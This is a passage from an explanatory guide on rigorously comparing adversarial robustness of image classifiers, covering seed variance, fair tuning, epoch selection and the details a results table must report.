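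A stable clean error doesn't guarantee a stable robust error. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. Clean error had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of 100 test images that a verification program could prove safe at a budget of 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 points. That share fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a slight difference between two networks could change it a lot. For adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, error under attack rises much more gradually as the budget grows, and the spreads in the table suggest that Le and Cao's figure does not apply to them. Still, none of the 11 papers on provable robustness that Le and Cao surveyed reported a confidence interval.

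### Designing the comparison

The researcher should use the same network, training images, training attack and number of epochs for A and B. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay with equal effort for each function is fairer than using the same values for both. For example, the researcher could choose twelve combinations in advance and try them all with each function.

Giving one activation function more tuning runs than the other can produce a lead even when the two are equally good. If ten training runs differ only by luck, the best of them will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations, or roughly 0.5 points here. The main sweep in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* had 150 runs. Picking the best of 150 equally good runs would gain about 0.8 points by luck, so most of that study's 3.1-point lead over an untuned GELU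 must have another cause. To remove the luck, the researcher can pick the best setting for each function and then train it again with five new seeds.

De Jorge and colleagues encountered a case of this when training on ImageNet. While debugging, they changed the learning-rate schedule, which happened to lower their own method's errors. They then trained two competing methods with the new schedule and found that neither benefited, so their comparison did not depend on using the new schedule only for their own method.

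The last choice is which epoch's weights to keep. When de Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM on a long schedule, the error under attack was 51.52% at the best epoch and 63.44% at the last. Comparing A's best epoch with B's last could therefore produce a gap of about 12 points between identical functions. The researcher should apply the same rule to both and choose the epoch using held-out validation images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) instead kept the network with the lowest PGD-10 error on the test images. This makes the reported error slightly too low, especially for a function whose error varies a lot from epoch to epoch.

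### What a results table must state

According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), tests of attacks have often used different models and metrics, inconsistent implementations and unequal amounts of computation. A table of results should contain enough detail for a reader to spot such differences. Each missing item allows a particular mistake:

| Item | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
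|---|---|
| Norm, the way of measuring the size of a change | That Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with an AutoAttack error of 32.3% is more robust than their network with 46.6%. Croce and Hein limited the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5 for the 32.3%, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value if spread evenly, and each value to 8/255 for the 46.6%. |
| ε | That a network is better when its test was easier. With PGD-10 training, de Jorge and colleagues measured an error of 31.7% at 4/255 and 48.7% at 8/255. |
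| Steps | That B is four points better than A, from a 10-step test. |
| Step size | That any 50-step attack is thorough. With steps of 0.25/255, it can move a pixel value by only 12.5/255, when the value may need to travel 16/255. |
| Restarts | That a gap of a few tenths of a point is real, when one network faced a single run and the other faced twenty. |
| Loss | That a network is robust, when its cross-entropy gradient has merely rounded to zero. |
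| Images tested | That a 2-point lead on 1,000 images is more than chance. |
| Seeds | That a 0.3-point lead comes from the activation function, when a second run might reverse it. |
| Clean error | That a lower error under attack came free. When de Jorge and colleagues trained one method at 12/255 instead of 8/255, its error under attack at 8/255 fell from 51.9% to 49.4%, but its clean error rose from 18.1% to 26.7%. |
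| A standard strong attack | That A and B are within a point of each other, as under PGD-50, when AutoAttack puts them five points apart. |

Carlini and colleagues also recommend publishing the code and the trained networks, since a short paper rarely has room for every detail. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined the 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.
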